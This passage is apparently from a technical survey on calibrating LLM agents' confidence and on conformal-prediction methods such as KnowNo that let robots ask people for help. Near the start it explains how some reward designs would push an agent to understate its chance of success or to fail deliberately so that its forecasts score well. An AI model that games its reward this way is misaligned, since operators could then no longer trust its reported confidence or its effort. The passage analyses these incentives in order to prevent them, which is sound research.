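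Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is smallest when $c = p$. An agent with a 20% chance of success expects a reward of 0.84 if it reports 20%, 0.80 if it reports 0% and 0.48 if it reports 80%. If the reward were instead $1 - |c - Y|$, the same agent would expect 0.68 for honestly reporting 20% and 0.80 for reporting 0%, so training would push it to understate its chance of success.

An agent that failed every time and always reported 0% would get the full reward for its forecasts, because $p(1-p)$ would be zero. Hathidara removes this incentive to fail by also rewarding success itself, with equal weight. An honest agent's expected total is then $p + 1 - p(1-p) = 1 + p^2$, which is lowest for an agent that always fails. In the experiment, the success rate stayed at about 20%.

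Hathidara never trained the live agent on this rule alone. Two of the four versions added a small bonus, $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, to keep the reported probability $c$ away from 0% and 100%. When this bonus is added to the plain Brier reward, an agent whose chance of success is $p$ does best by reporting $(p+0.2)/1.4$, so an agent with a 6% chance does best by reporting 19%. That may be why those two versions ended with calibration errors of about 0.115, twice those of the other two, which used a different bonus.

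All four still improved greatly on the untrained agent, whose calibration error was 0.42. But Hathidara points out that much of the improvement comes from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts run longer, so only about 6% of all steps belong to successful attempts. The untrained agent reported an average chance of success of 48%, while the trained agents' averages were between 8% and 16%. A program that reported the same 5% or 6% at every step would have about the same Brier score as the trained agents.

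Over whole episodes, the step count alone predicts the outcome better than the agent's stated confidence does. The first three steps of each episode give better evidence, because the length of the attempt can't reveal the outcome that early. Of these early steps, 20% belong to successful attempts. Among the tenth with the highest stated confidence, the share was 49% before training and 56% to 66% after it.

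Hathidara then separates two abilities that this result mixes. One is telling tasks the agent will solve from tasks it won't, and the other is telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task:

| AUROC in the first three steps | Untrained | Trained, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All steps compared | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Different tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

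The agent became somewhat better at recognising which tasks it would fail, though only one of the four gains on this measure was statistically significant. It didn't detectably improve at recognising which attempts would fail. The clearest gain came at the first step, before any feedback, when overall AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check, the untrained agent began all 64 tasks by estimating its chance of success at exactly 50%.

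An operator needs the first ability to decide whether to hand over a task and the second to decide whether to interrupt a run. Even for the handover decision, training helped little once the agent had taken a few steps. If the operator had continued only with the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, 36% of attempts would have succeeded with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones.

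In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did make the agent's early confidence estimates better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara couldn't determine whether the calibration reward caused this or the agent had learnt to write its confidence in the required format more often.

### Choosing the success rate first

Conformal prediction turns the procedure round. The operator names a success rate, and the robot asks for help often enough to meet it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this for planners built on language models, under the name KnowNo:

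1. People label the correct next action in a set of example scenarios, and the program records the score that the language model gave to each correct action.
2. The program sets a threshold that few of these scores fall below.
3. In a new scenario, the model proposes four actions, adds "an option not listed here", and scores all five. The program keeps those that reach the threshold.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

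A small example shows where the guarantee comes from. With 19 example scenarios and a target of 90%, the program uses the second-lowest score as its threshold. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the two lowest places, and so falls below the threshold, is 2/20, or 10%.

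Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. With a target of 75%, the threshold would be the fifth-lowest score. If that score were 0.40, only the plastic bowl would remain and the robot would act without asking.

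For a mission with several steps, the program records the lowest score given to any correct action in each example mission. It uses these scores to set one threshold for the whole mission, so it does not need to multiply the steps' probabilities or assume that the steps are independent.

The method works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, but the robot then asks for help more often. To meet a target success rate of 85% on kitchen tasks, it needed help in 67% of trials with Google's PaLM 2 model and in 86% with GPT-3.5. Operators therefore need to know the help rate as well as the target, because a robot that always asked for help could meet any target without being able to do anything alone. When a robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. Without help, it succeeded in 38%.

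### An average over missions

The guarantee applies to the share of missions that succeed, not to the next mission. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this kind of guarantee marginal. A robot can meet a 90% target overall and still fail half the time on ambiguous instructions, just as the delivery robot's overall success rate was a bad guide to missions across a cluttered floor. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes the method as bounding the risk of failure without verifying individual actions, so it can't show that any particular action is correct.

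The average is also taken over the random choice of examples. An unrepresentative set gives a threshold that is too high or too low for every later mission. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues aim higher than their target. With their 400 examples, aiming for roughly 89% makes it 99% certain that the real rate is at least 85%.

The promise depends on three further assumptions, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also lists:

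- New missions come from the same distribution as the examples. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which concerns a different problem, shows the cost of a shift. If the new distribution assigns any event a probability at most 0.1 away from the old one, a guarantee of 90% drops to 80%.
- The person answers correctly. This is plausible for a question about two bowls. It would be much less so if a coding agent asked someone to choose between two 107-line patches.
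- The robot can do what it chooses to do. In the kitchen trials with the 85% target, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

The first assumption can fail even when the tasks stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines models whose thresholds are set while they answer alone, but which then work in a group and read other agents' answers. Those answers change the model's scores, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. An operator who adds a second agent to a tested system would need to recalibrate it.

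### Fewer questions and complete runs

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the user writes the mission as a logical formula whose parts are plain-language subtasks. A conventional planner then gives the language model one subtask at a time. If the model is unsure how to do it, the robot first looks for a different subtask that would also advance the mission, and asks a person only if there is none. With a target of 90% and the Llama 2-13B model, the help rate was 9%, compared with 81% for KnowNo, but the method requires the user to write the formula.

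In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) retrain the language model itself. Their training penalises a wrong action that scores above the threshold, but only when the correct action is above it too, so the model learns to score correct actions above the threshold before it learns to score wrong ones below it. They report lower help rates than with other ways of retraining. After retraining, they set a new threshold using fresh examples, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the training worked.

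*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the idea to robots whose movements come from a learned policy. A second learned model predicts the result of the policy's actions, and a vision-language model compares this prediction with what the person might have meant. Listing the possible intentions first made the vision-language model less overconfident about tasks the robot couldn't do and reduced unnecessary questions.

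A robot can pick the right action and then drop the bowl, and none of these changes deals with that kind of failure. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete runs of the task to set the threshold for asking an expert. A dropped bowl then counts as a failure, just as a wrong choice does, so the operator's target refers to finished tasks instead of correct plans. Setting the threshold this way requires letting the robot attempt many whole tasks and recording how each one ended.
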